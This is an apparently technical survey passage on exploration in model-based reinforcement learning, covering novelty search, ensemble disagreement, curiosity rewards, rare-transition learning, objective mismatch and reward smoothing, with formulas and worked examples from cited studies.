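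In the maze with a dead end beside the exit, selection by reward soon fills the population with robots that drive into the dead end. Under novelty search, the first robot to stop there gets a high score, but the next scores almost nothing because it stops so close to the first. The search moves on to other corridors, including the one that leads away from the exit before turning back towards it.

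Novelty search depends heavily on how the robots' behavior is described. If the description covered every wheel movement, robots could keep finding new ways to move around in the dead end. Novelty search also takes many trials, because it has to work through everything that counts as new. Kaushik and colleagues say this family of methods needs thousands of episodes or more, whereas a real robot can often manage only a few dozen.

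Go-Explore (2019), from a group that included Lehman and Stanley, added an archive of the situations the agent has reached. The agent returns to one of these situations, explores from there with random actions, and stores any new ones it finds. In the corridor with 20 forks where a mistake ends the episode, random behaviour needs about a million attempts, while an agent that can return to the last fork it passed makes about 20 wrong guesses on average.

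Go-Explore got much further in *Montezuma's Revenge* than earlier algorithms, but its first version returned to a situation by resetting the game to a saved state, which a real robot can't do. A later version learned a policy for getting back, so it doesn't need resets, but the agent can fail on the way.

### Multi-DEX: novelty search inside a model

Kaushik and colleagues cut the number of real trials by running the search inside a learned model. Their algorithm, Multi-DEX, refits a Gaussian-process model after every episode, tries out a large number of policies in it, and runs one of them on the robot. It scores a policy with parameters $\theta$ on three objectives, all of which it maximises:

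$$
\begin{aligned}
J_r(\theta) &= \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\hat s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \hat s_t) && \text{(reward)}\\
J_n(\theta) &= \min_{\beta \in \mathcal{B}} \lVert \beta_\theta - \beta \rVert^2 && \text{(novelty)}\\
J_\sigma(\theta) &= -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \sigma_t \rVert^2 && \text{(model certainty)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The states $\hat s_t$ are the model's mean predictions, so $J_r$ is the return a greedy agent would maximise. The vector $\beta_\theta$ lists the predicted states at ten equally spaced moments of the episode, and the archive $\mathcal{B}$ holds the same lists for policies the robot has already run. A policy's novelty is the squared distance between its list and the closest one in the archive. In the third objective, $\sigma_t$ contains the model's standard deviations at step $t$, so a policy scores well if it stays where the model's predictions have low uncertainty.

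Unlike optimism, which seeks out uncertainty, the third objective avoids it. This keeps the predicted novelty realistic, because the robot will probably do something else when the model's predictions are highly uncertain. The first two objectives still leave plenty of room for discovery. A trajectory through familiar positions in an unfamiliar order counts as new, and the robot can run into a rare transition that the model didn't predict. For example, a policy that sweeps the arm past the handle has high novelty even if the model predicts with certainty that the drawer will stay shut.

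The archive stores predicted trajectories instead of observed ones so that the search does not keep proposing the same impossible trajectory. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the arm can pass through the front of the cabinet. When the robot tries this, the arm stops. If the archive stored the observed trajectory, the predicted one would still look new, and the search could propose it after every episode. Storing the prediction reduces its novelty to zero.

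Multi-DEX treats the three objectives separately instead of adding them together. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. An evolutionary algorithm called NSGA-II searches for the Pareto set, the policies that no other policy dominates. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, the robot runs the policy in this set with the highest predicted return. Otherwise it runs a random policy from the set. Kaushik and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.3$ or $0.4$. When policies tie on predicted return, as they do before the first reward, Multi-DEX favours the more novel and more certain ones.

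A weighted sum of reward and novelty can miss good compromises. Suppose one policy scores 10 for reward and 0 for novelty, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. Neither of the others dominates the third, so it stays in the Pareto set. But if the weights add to one, its weighted score is always 4, while at least one of the others always scores 5 or more. In the experiments, a fixed weighting failed completely on the first task below. Switching at random between several weightings did about as well as the Pareto version on that task, but worse on the second.

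Both main tasks use a simulated arm with two joints and episodes of four seconds. In the first, the arm has to touch one region, which flips a switch in the state, and then reach a goal. If $\Delta$ is the distance from the arm's tip to the goal, the reward per step is

$$r = \begin{cases} e^{-12.5\,\Delta^2} & \text{if the switch is on and } \Delta < 0.1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The reward is at least 0.88 near the goal and zero everywhere else, and going straight to the goal earns nothing. The agent has to learn this reward function from data.

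Kaushik and colleagues ran each method 20 times. The model-based methods, Multi-DEX and Black-DROPS, were limited to 250 trials per run, and four model-free methods to 2,500. Two of the model-free methods, TRPO-VIME and GEP-PG, use curiosity-driven exploration. Multi-DEX found good policies in under 100 trials, or about seven minutes of interaction. No other method reached a similar reward within its trial limit, and the median reward for Black-DROPS stayed close to zero.

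In the second task, the arm has to open a drawer and then return to an upright position. With joint angles $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ measured from upright and the drawer open by $\delta$, the reward per step is

$$r = \delta + \begin{cases} e^{-\theta_0^2-\theta_1^2} & \text{if } \delta > 0.2,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first term rewards pulling the drawer further and faster. The second can reach 1 per step but is almost flat far from upright, and with both joints at 1.5 radians it is only about 0.01. Black-DROPS and TRPO, which don't explore deliberately, learned only to open the drawer quickly. Multi-DEX found the full behaviour in about 200 trials, or 14 minutes. The other three methods either failed to converge or needed more than 2,500 trials to do as well.

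In a supplementary pendulum task, applying maximum torque for a full episode incurs a total penalty of 0.16, while each step upright earns 10. The methods without deliberate exploration still learned to apply almost no torque. Multi-DEX solved the task within 100 trials.

These results show that novelty can overcome sparse and deceptive rewards within a realistic number of trials, but they don't isolate its effect. Multi-DEX also trains its model on a balanced mix of rewarded and unrewarded episodes, which may explain part of its lead on the drawer task. The mix is less likely to explain its lead on the first task, because it can't help an agent that has found hardly any reward, and the best reward Black-DROPS had found there was still close to zero in the median run.

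A bigger concern is how Multi-DEX scales to robots with more joints. When Kaushik and colleagues gave the drawer-opening arm four joints instead of two, Multi-DEX needed about 1,000 trials, five times as many, because there are more new ways to move four joints.

### Planning towards disagreement

Distance between trajectories is a useful measure of novelty when the state consists of a few joint angles, but much less useful for camera images, where a shadow can change thousands of pixels. Ensemble disagreement is a more general measure. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) rewards the agent for going where the networks' predictions differ.

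Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, use a similar signal to plan ahead. Many curiosity methods are reactive: the agent stumbles on something new, computes a bonus and then learns to go back, by which time the place may no longer be new. Shyam and colleagues' algorithm, MAX, searches the model for actions that should lead to disagreement before the agent has been there. Its reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

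$$u(s,a) = H\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(\cdot \mid s,a)\right) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H\big(p_i(\cdot \mid s,a)\big),$$

where $p_i$ is the prediction of network $i$ and $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. If every network gives the drawer a 50% chance of opening, both terms are 1 bit and the reward is zero, because the networks agree that the outcome is random. If half of them are certain that it will open and the other half are certain that it won't, the first term is 1, the second is 0 and the reward is a full bit. Shyam and colleagues prove that, for an ideal set of models, $u$ equals the information that the agent expects to gain about the environment.

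This formula assigns little value to information about rare outcomes. If four networks give the door to the high-reward room no chance of opening and a fifth gives it a 4% chance, the formula assigns about 0.019 bits to trying the door, roughly a fiftieth of the value for the evenly split vote. Because $u$ ignores reward, MAX would explore many less important uncertainties first.

MAX works well when the hard part is reaching new places. Shyam and colleagues tested it on a chain of 50 states where "left" and "right" swap their effects in about half of the states. MAX tried every transition within about 15 episodes, while two model-free exploration methods had tried 40% of them after 60. Adding randomness at one end of the chain slowed MAX but didn't trap it. In a U-shaped maze, a simulated four-legged robot using MAX reached the far end in 40 episodes, when the reactive methods were about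 halfway.

However, none of the methods could use the resulting models to plan a task in the maze, even with larger networks and longer training. Shyam and colleagues attributed this to difficulties such as prediction errors that build up over long plans. Exploration had cleared only the first of the three hurdles, since the agent had encountered the far end of the maze but couldn't plan its way there.

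Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, brought the idea to Dreamer. Their agent, Plan2Explore, adds five small networks to the world model, each of which predicts a compressed version of the next image. Its exploration reward is the variance of their predictions $\mu_k$ around the mean $\bar\mu$:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(\mu_k(s,a) - \bar\mu(s,a)\big)^2, \qquad K = 5.$$

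An actor and critic learn to maximise this reward in imagined rollouts, without using the task reward. Once given a task, the agent trains a second policy in the same world model. Across 20 simulated control tasks with image inputs, Plan2Explore performed almost as well as a Dreamer agent trained with the task reward throughout. Plan2Explore had no task-specific practice, so the data it gathered through curiosity already contained most of the information those tasks required.

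*Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (Henaff, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to explore where models disagree. If two candidate models predict clearly different states under some policy, at least one of them is wrong, and running that policy provides the data to reject it. The agent repeats this until the remaining models no longer disagree enough under any policy. At that point, the best policy for any remaining model is close to the best in the real environment. The number of episodes needed grows only polynomially with the episode length, the number of actions and a measure of the environment's complexity. The proof assumes that the true model is among the candidates and that the agent can plan perfectly.

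Henaff also tested a neural-network version on a task that resembles a combination lock with deceptive rewards. One wrong move leads to a state with no way back, and small rewards encourage these wrong moves. On the longer locks, only the disagreement-driven agent found the best behaviour. Three model-free agents, including one with a novelty bonus, stayed with the small rewards. The disagreement-driven agent necessarily earned less than they did while it explored.

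Even then, the misleading rewards could pull its planner off course, so Henaff trained a separate policy on the collected data.

Henaff acknowledges the risk that a whole ensemble agrees on a wrong prediction, but found that four to eight networks with different starting weights and training batches were varied enough. But in *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020), MAX beat the paper's own method only when its ensemble had 16 or more networks, and fell well behind with smaller ensembles. The right number probably depends on the task, and agreement among only five networks does not prove that there is nothing left to find.

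### The noise trap

A single model can also provide a curiosity reward. The oldest version, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, rewards the agent for the model's prediction error. This works if errors always come from a lack of data. But the agent can earn the reward forever by watching a television that shows random static, because the model's error on it never falls.

The remedy is to pay only for error that the model can still get rid of. Schmidhuber's second version, also from 1991, paid for the drop in error after a training step. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from a broader goal: reducing the model's error on everything the agent has visited so far. Added up over the whole of training, these reductions largely cancel out. Each visited transition contributes its error at the time of the visit minus its error at the end of training. This suggests the reward

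$$r_t = e_t(s_t,a_t) - \phi(s_t,a_t),$$

where $e_t$ is the current prediction error and $\phi$ is an estimate of the error that will remain once the model has learned all it can. A second network learns $\phi$ from the errors left after each training step. (Bhaskara and Wang call it a critic, but it has nothing to do with the critic that estimates returns.) It can learn quickly because it only has to predict how hard a transition is, not what will happen.

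The test is a grid of 900 cells, where each cell shows the agent a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in one half has its own fixed pattern, while cells in the other half show a new random pattern on every visit. The table gives the world model's error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs.

| Exploration reward | Final error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
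| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Drop in error after one training step | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation on position | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic with the true noise level | 1.74 |

Random network distillation trains one network to imitate another with fixed random weights, and rewards the agent for reaching inputs where the imitation is still poor. This roughly measures how unfamiliar an input is. When the input was the pixel pattern instead of the position, the agent fell into the trap here too, with an error of 6.84. Several of the curiosity rewards gave worse results than using no curiosity reward.

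Curiosity-Critic spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half of the grid, compared with 43% for random moves. The evidence comes from a single small grid, and Bhaskara and Wang deliberately left out ensemble methods, which take more computation because they need several models. Rewarding disagreement among those models also keeps an agent from being drawn to static, since networks that have seen enough static all predict the same average.

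Both remedies handle improbable outcomes poorly. Bhaskara and Wang note that the estimated floor $\phi$ also includes any error that the particular model can't reduce. If a drawer opens once in 1,000 pulls and the model averages those openings away, the agent will probably come to treat the latch as noise and stop exploring it.

### Whether novelty finds what the task needs

An agent can collect a lot of new experience and learn nothing useful. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, show this with a machine whose alarm will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between inspecting the machine and playing with a display. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off. The display shows random digits and colours that follow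 a rule the agent already knows.

Inspection is the better experiment because an agent that has inspected the machine knows the rule and could generate typical display output for itself, while an agent that has played can't work out whether a silent alarm will ring later. Yet several well-known intrinsic rewards favour playing. A reward for rarely seen observations favours it over any horizon of 64 steps or more, and a reward for surprising observations favours it at every discount factor. Empowerment, which rewards the agent for being able to influence what it will observe, also favours playing.

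Rewards for changes in belief do better, but it matters how the change is measured. Suppose an agent can either learn four unknown bits at once or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Information gain gives a reward of 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. If the reward is instead the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities, the agent gets $15/16 + 15/16 = 1.875$ for learning all four bits at once and 1 for each bit learned separately, or 3 in total, so it prefers the option in which it learns less.

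Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain always ranks a strictly more informative policy higher if there are finitely many possible environments and the agent gives each a positive probability. This is a reason to prefer MAX and Plan2Explore, which approximate information gain, to methods based on visit counts or raw prediction error. But the result applies to perfect optimisation, not to trained agents. Information gain also doesn't distinguish information the task requires from information it doesn't, so an agent gains as many bits from looking in an irrelevant drawer as from looking in the right one.

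How much this matters in practice depends on the task. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards in Dreamer-style agents with three kinds of world model. The agents first explored without a task and then had to perform one. Curiosity rewards, which here include prediction error and disagreement, did best overall, especially in world models that reconstruct their observations. No single reward was best everywhere, and simple versions often beat elaborate ones. Averaged over nine settings, plain disagreement improved results by 19.8% and MAX improved them by 18.0%.

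When controlling simulated bodies with joint sensors, many curious agents performed a new task as well as agents trained on it from the start. In Craftax Classic, a survival game where the player must gather materials and craft tools in the right order, the best curious agent reached only 51% of the performance of agents trained on the task from the start. Moving a body in varied ways covers most of what walking or standing requires, but an agent seeking novelty has a much harder time coming across the steps to make a stone pickaxe.

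In Craftax, exploring first helped once the agent had some practice on the task. The best exploration reward there was Never Give Up, which rewards states that are new both within the episode and over the agent's lifetime. After 500,000 steps of practice, the agent that had explored with it scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. The agent that started from scratch would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. But the other agent had already spent 5 million steps exploring, so exploring first would have saved no steps on a single task. It saves steps overall if several tasks share the same environment.

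More training in imagination didn't make up for missing experience. In Craftax, raising the number of policy updates inside the frozen world model from 50,000 to 500,000 didn't improve the policy further before practice, and it made the later practice less effective. Keller and colleagues suggest that the extra updates specialize the policy more narrowly to the part of the game that the model has already learned, which is the same problem that exploit-only training has.

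### Second Thoughts: comparing imagined returns

Tran and Yu (2026) argue in *Second Thoughts* that an agent with a task should look for actions that differ in return, rather than for unfamiliar states as such. Their method, SDI, adds an exploration bonus and a cautious planner to R2-Dreamer, an existing Dreamer-style agent, and does not need an ensemble.

For the bonus, the agent imagines five short action sequences from the same state and estimates the return of each. It also imagines one fixed sequence of its usual actions several times, to see how much the return varies by chance. The bonus is

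$$b = \frac{\text{standard deviation of return across the five sequences}}{\text{standard deviation of return across repeats of the usual sequence}}.$$

A high value means that the choice of action matters more than luck. The agent scales and caps the bonus, then adds it to the first reward of each imagined rollout. The bonus fades out after the first success in training.

The planner searches for a sequence with a high predicted return. Because the winner of such a search may owe its score to lucky draws, the agent simulates it again with four fresh rollouts and does the same for its usual actions. It then follows the first action of the plan only if

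$$\bar G_{\text{plan}} - \bar G_{\text{usual}} > 2\,s_{\text{usual}},$$

where $\bar G$ is the average return and $s_{\text{usual}}$ is the standard deviation for the usual actions. If the usual actions return 1 on average with a standard deviation of 0.2, a plan has to promise more than 1.4. The planner switches on when learning stalls and operates only during training. It therefore helps the final policy only through the data it collects.

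Tran and Yu tested SDI on ten sparse-reward manipulation tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark for simulated robot arms. SDI's average success rate was 0.84, compared with 0.24 for DreamerV3 and 0.05 for Plan2Explore. R2-Dreamer is a fairer baseline because SDI builds on it. R2-Dreamer alone reached 0.60, so the better base agent accounts for more than half of SDI's lead over DreamerV3.

Plan2Explore's low score is strong evidence that seeking novelty alone can fail to produce the behavior a task needs. An arm can move in many new ways without fitting a peg into a hole. But in a door-opening task for a simulated hand, Plan2Explore succeeded 85% of the time, as often as SDI, while DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer never succeeded.

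The ablations, on three tasks that require precise movements, suggest that most of SDI's gain comes from the planner:

| Version | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| SDI | 0.53 |
| Planner follows every plan | 0.32 |
| Planner available about half of the time | 0.16 |
| R2-Dreamer alone | 0.08 |
| Exploration bonus always on, no planner | 0.06 |

The bonus alone did not help on these tasks. It might help when combined with the planner, but Tran and Yu's ablations don't include a version of SDI with only the bonus removed. If the reward model predicts zero everywhere before the first reward, imagined returns differ only through errors in the critic, and the bonus probably steers the agent in arbitrary directions.

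To check the acceptance rule, Tran and Yu restored saved simulator states and ran both the plan and the usual action from each. Plans with the smallest predicted advantage, relative to the usual variation, beat the usual action about 24% of the time, and those with the largest did so about 42% of the time. The rule therefore favors better plans, but even the most promising ones failed to improve on the usual action more than half the time. In longer tests from states where the usual policy fails, selective planning succeeded in 44 of 1,054 attempts and unrestricted planning in 25. From states where the usual policy succeeds, selective planning failed in 13 of 746 attempts and unrestricted planning in 31.

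In *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also try to direct curiosity towards the task. Their agent favours actions that reveal hidden properties. For example, lifting two cubes reveals which is heavier. The agent's policy uses only the parts of the model's state that help predict reward.

### Choosing between novelty and optimism

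The choice between optimism and novelty depends mostly on whether the agent can already predict where a reward might be. Optimism is usually better if the designer supplies the reward function, or if the agent has found some reward and needs a better way to get it, because optimism ignores novelty that can't increase reward. If the agent has to learn the reward function and has seen only zero rewards, H-UCRL gives it no direction to explore, but novelty and SOMBRL's uncertainty bonus still do.

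Novelty becomes less attractive as the number of possible behaviours grows. Multi-DEX is a sensible starting point when there are only a few joints and relevant state variables. Disagreement in a world model is more practical with images, and raw prediction error is safe only if the environment contains no rich source of noise. The Meta-World results are a reason not to rely on novelty alone for precise manipulation from images.

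Deception affects how long an agent should explore. SDI reduces its bonus after the first success, which makes sense if success means the agent has solved the task. If the first reward might be a lesser one, as when the drawer is open but the arm has not yet returned upright, the agent should keep exploring. Multi-DEX does this by using a randomly chosen policy from the Pareto set in 30% or 40% of its episodes.

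Novelty suits transitions that are rare because the agent seldom reaches the right place. It is a poor fit for the stiff latch, since pulling stops being new after the first few attempts. In that case, optimism about the chance of success can keep the agent pulling.

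## Teaching the model a transition it has rarely seen

Good exploration can put a rare transition in the replay buffer, but the model may still fail to learn it. In Multi-DEX's first task, for example, a simulated arm has to turn on a switch by touching a blue region and then reach a green goal. Kaushik and colleagues treat the switch as a third state variable beside the two joint angles, with a value of 0 or 1. The switch flips only once in the 40 steps of each successful episode.

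Their Gaussian-process model will probably treat that flip as an outlier, because it estimates the noise level from the data. A low noise level would force the prediction to pass close to every data point, but a higher one lets the model attribute a lone flip to noise.

### From one flip in 50 to none

Suppose the buffer holds 50 transitions in which the tip of the arm is near the edge of the blue region. In one of them, the tip crosses the edge, which flips the switch. If the model can't tell that transition from the others, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average, $1/50 = 0.02$. An imagined rollout then moves the switch from 0 to 0.02, a value it never has in reality. If the agent rounds this to the nearest valid value, the switch stays off however many rollouts the planner runs.

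Also predicting a variance doesn't help much. A normal distribution fitted to the same 50 cases has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98} = 0.14$, so a full flip is seven standard deviations from the mean. Even if the agent samples from this distribution and rounds values above 0.5 up to 1, the switch flips in about one sample in 3,300.

A model that samples discrete outcomes does much better. It gives "off" a probability of 98% and "on" 2%, so the switch flips in 2% of simulated passes. A planner that simulates 100 passes gets two flips on average, but none about 13% of the time. The model still underestimates the plan's value because it hasn't yet learned that the arm could flip the switch every time by moving slightly further.

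### Why training gives the flip so little weight

Most dynamics models learn by maximum likelihood, so training adjusts them to make the recorded transitions as probable as possible. It weights every transition equally, regardless of its value to the agent.

Suppose the buffer contains 10,000 transitions, including the 50 near the edge. A discrete model that gives each of the 50 a 2% chance of a flip loses $-\ln 0.02 \approx 3.9$ in log-probability on the one that flips and about 1.0 in total on the other 49. Learning exactly where the edge is would recover this 4.9, or about 0.0005 per transition. For a normally distributed prediction, reducing the typical error on one joint angle by 0.05% improves the log-likelihood by the same amount. A model can easily fail to learn the flip, because training stops early or the network has limited capacity, and still have an excellent likelihood.

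Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the general problem its name. Training and control solve two separate problems:

$$\max_{\hat p} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \hat p(s'_i \mid s_i,a_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+T}} \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i,a_i)\right].$$

The training objective does not depend on the reward. Lambert and colleagues compared 1,000 models of a cart-pole task and 2,400 of Half-Cheetah. Models with a higher likelihood on data from expert behaviour tended to produce more reward, but likelihood on data from the whole state space had no clear relationship with reward.

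They also started with a cart-pole model that let a planner earn a reward of 176, and searched for changes to the model that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. By changing only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters, they cut the reward to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. The planned actions were similar before and after, except at one early peak. Because the search was adversarial, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model. But it does show that a good likelihood doesn't prove a model is good enough for control.

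In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a language-model agent in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. Their world model exactly predicted 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects. When the agent chose actions by looking one step ahead in the real environment, it succeeded in 70.4% of games. Removing newly revealed objects from those real observations lowered this to 59.1%, close to the 56.9% it reached by majority vote without looking ahead. Most of the benefit of looking ahead therefore depended on a small set of details that the model predicted poorly. The model's imperfect predictions were still useful, since the agent succeeded in 66.4% of games when it looked ahead in the model instead of the real environment.

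The argument for leaving the training objective alone depends on keeping more than one model. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that, in Bayesian theory, learning from single transitions is optimal because it retains everything the data contains about the dynamics. A Bayesian agent keeps every plausible model, including those in which the edge of the blue region flips the switch, but training that keeps only the best fit can discard them.

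### Replaying what is rare

Multi-DEX changes the data the model learns from. It stores episodes with some reward in one buffer and episodes without reward in another. It limits the unrewarded buffer to the size of the rewarded one, dropping the oldest unrewarded episodes first, and trains the model on both buffers.

Suppose 5 episodes out of 100 earned a reward and the switch never flipped in the others. If the model trained on all 100, one transition in 800 would be a flip. With equal buffers, it trains on the 5 rewarded episodes and the latest 5 unrewarded ones, so one transition in 80 is a flip, but the other 90 unrewarded episodes go unused. The main comparisons don't separate the effect of the buffers from that of the exploration method.

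Multi-DEX sorts episodes by reward, not by whether they contain a rare transition. If the arm flips the switch and then misses the goal, the episode receives no reward, and newer failures eventually replace it in the buffer. The equal buffers therefore help only after the arm has completed the whole sequence at least once.

Curious Replay doesn't need a reward to identify useful data. Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, give each stored transition the priority

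$$p_i = c\,\beta^{v_i} + \big(|\mathcal{L}_i| + \epsilon\big)^{\alpha}$$

and sample it for training in proportion to $p_i$. Here $v_i$ is the number of times that the model has already trained on the transition, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the model's loss on it. With their settings, $c = 10{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.7$, the first term falls to about 280 after ten replays and 8 after twenty. From then on the loss matters more. Since $\alpha$ is also 0.7, a transition with ten times the loss of another gets about five times the priority from the second term.

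Kauvar and colleagues tested this in an empty arena where a ball appeared after 500,000 steps. A Plan2Explore agent recorded the ball in tens of thousands of observations, yet its world model still represented the ball poorly. With Curious Replay, the model quickly learned to represent the ball and the agent began interacting with it more than six times sooner, so learning better from old data also improved exploration.

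In Crafter, the survival game on which Craftax Classic is based, Curious Replay raised DreamerV3's score from 14.5 to 19.4. The score was 17.3 with only the loss term and 16.2 with only the replay count. With Curious Replay, the agent trained more often on moments when it held recently discovered resources, and it succeeded more often at later achievements such as making a stone pickaxe.

The results were less encouraging on 20 standard control tasks. The average barely changed, and Curious Replay did worse on a sparse-reward cart-pole swing-up and on a pendulum swing-up. Designers would most want help with tasks like these. One possible reason is that Dreamer's loss combines errors in the image, the reward and the internal state. A flip that changes only a few pixels may add too little to that total for Curious Replay to prioritize it.

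Ding, Li and Xie (2026), in *WorldGraph*, use rarity itself as the weight. Their model predicts changes in networks, such as trade between countries, and learns by reinforcement learning from several sampled predictions, which it scores against what really happened. It sorts past changes into types and gives type $i$, with frequency $\hat p_i$, a share of the samples equal to

$$\frac{e^{1/\hat p_i}}{\sum_j e^{1/\hat p_j}},$$

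after reserving two samples for every type. The exponential makes this rule extreme. With two types at 70% and 30%, the rarer one gets 87% of the unreserved samples. At 98% and 2% it gets practically all of them, so out of ten samples the rare type receives eight.

On the trade data, where node deletions are rare, WorldGraph scored 0.64 out of 1 for predicting them. The best of ten other models scored 0.15, and two scored zero. Rarity weighting accounts for only part of this lead. Removing it lowered the average of four scores on the trade data by 4.2 points, while removing the part of the model that encodes history lowered it by 10.2 points. On a prediction task with an email network, the drop without rarity weighting was only 0.55 points. The method also requires the designer to define types of change in advance, which is easy for a switch but much harder for camera images.

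### Weighting errors by what they cost

A value-aware loss penalises a prediction error according to how much it changes the agent's estimate of future return. If the goal is worth 20 with the switch on and nothing with it off, a wrong prediction of the switch matters a lot, while a small error in a joint angle may hardly matter. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) weights errors using the slope of the value function. On a standard set of simulated robot tasks, large networks did about as well with this loss as with maximum likelihood. This loss did much better when the problem contained extra complications or the network was too small to model everything.

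In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) train the model and the policy on one shared objective, a lower bound on the expected return. They report results that are competitive overall and better on certain hard exploration tasks.

Both approaches make sense once the agent has learned that the switch is valuable. Before the first reward, the critic probably assigns the same value to "on" and "off". The slope is then close to zero, and a value-aware loss can give the flip even less weight than maximum likelihood does. A value-aware loss is therefore a poor choice for an agent that has not yet received a reward, unless it is combined with some of the maximum-likelihood loss.

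Lambert and colleagues' own remedy has a similar limitation. They gave more weight to transitions near an expert's trajectory, which helped the cart-pole agent learn from small datasets but made results more variable with larger ones. Training only on points very close to that trajectory worsened performance, because the planner's random variations took the cart to states the model hadn't been trained on. As they acknowledge, the method is impractical if nobody knows the best trajectory in advance.

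### Rewards that arrive on one step

Even if the dynamics model predicts the flip, the reward predictor may miss the reward that follows. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) found that DreamerV3's reward predictor missed most of the sparse rewards in several tasks, including rewards already in the agent's replay buffer. In one task, a robot had to push a block into a bin, push another off the table and press a button. The agent learned the first step but got stuck on the second because the predictor didn't reliably predict the reward for completing it.

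Their explanation is about timing. Suppose a block touches the bin at step 100, which gives a reward of 1, but the camera image doesn't show the exact moment of contact. If the model predicts the reward at step 101, its squared error is 1 at step 100 and 1 at step 101, a total of 2. Predicting zero throughout gives an error of only 1, so the model's error is lower if it never predicts the reward than if it predicts it one step late.

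DreamSmooth spreads each reward over neighbouring steps before storing the episode:

$$\tilde r_t = \sum_{i=-L}^{L} f_i\, r_{t+i}, \qquad \sum_{i=-L}^{L} f_i = 1.$$

With equal weights over nine steps, the reward of 1 becomes nine rewards of $1/9$. Predicting zero gives a squared error of $9 \times (1/9)^2 \approx 0.11$. Predicting the reward one step late is now better than predicting zero, with an error of $2 \times (1/9)^2 \approx 0.02$, because only the two ends of the window are wrong.

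Smoothing improved DreamerV3 on the robot desk, on turning a block in a simulated hand and on loading rocks into a truck, each with three random seeds. To test whether scarcity alone caused the problem, Lee and colleagues also drew half of the training sequences from those that contained a sparse reward. This helped on the desk task, but the agent learned more slowly than with smoothing. Enlarging the reward network made almost no difference. DreamerV3 normally trains its reward predictor with a loss other than squared error, so squared error can't be the whole explanation.

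Better reward prediction did not always produce a better agent. In Crafter, smoothing improved the predictions for 15 of 19 achievements, yet the agent did worse with either of the two versions that spread rewards both forwards and backwards in time. Lee and colleagues suspect that false positives are the cause. A model trained on such rewards predicts some reward before the event, so the agent could collect reward in imagined rollouts by approaching an achievement without completing it. Spreading rewards only forwards avoids this problem. Lee and colleagues prove that a policy optimal for the forward-smoothed rewards is also optimal for the original ones, provided that the state includes the agent's history.

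### When extra weight distorts the odds

Training more often on flips has a side effect. If the true chance of a flip is $p$ and each flip counts $w$ times, a model that fits the weighted data perfectly predicts

$$q = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}.$$

In the example with 50 transitions, a weight of 50 makes the one flip count as much as 50 ordinary transitions, so the model's predicted chance of a flip rises from 2% to $1/1.98$, or about 50%. The table shows the effect for other chances.

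| True chance of the event | Predicted with weight 10 | Predicted with weight 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| 2% | 17% | 51% |
| 50% | 91% | 98% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The distortion disappears at probabilities of 0% and 100%, so it does no harm for the switch once the model has learned where the edge is. The model then predicts a flip with certainty on one side and no flip on the other, whatever the weight. Until then, an inflated probability may even help, because flips occur in half of the planner's rollouts and it sends the arm back for more data.

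If the transition is truly random, the distortion is permanent. Suppose the drawer whose stiff latch gives way once in 1,000 pulls gives a reward of 100 when it opens, and each pull has a penalty of 1. The true value of a pull is $0.1 - 1 = -0.9$. If each opening counts 1,000 times, the model predicts a 50% chance of opening and values the pull at 49. An exploit-only agent normally corrects an overestimate by trying the action, but that doesn't work here because each new opening also counts 1,000 times. After 5,000 pulls, the agent has seen about five openings, which count as 5,000 against 4,995 failures, so the model still predicts about 50%.

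Curious Replay has a milder version of this bias because its loss term favours surprising outcomes. As the model assigns a higher chance to the rare event, the event's loss falls and its extra weight shrinks. If the loss came only from predicting whether the event occurs, and the count term had faded, the model would settle on a predicted chance of about 12% for a random event whose true chance is 2%. Dreamer's other losses would probably dilute this effect, but the published algorithm does not correct for it.

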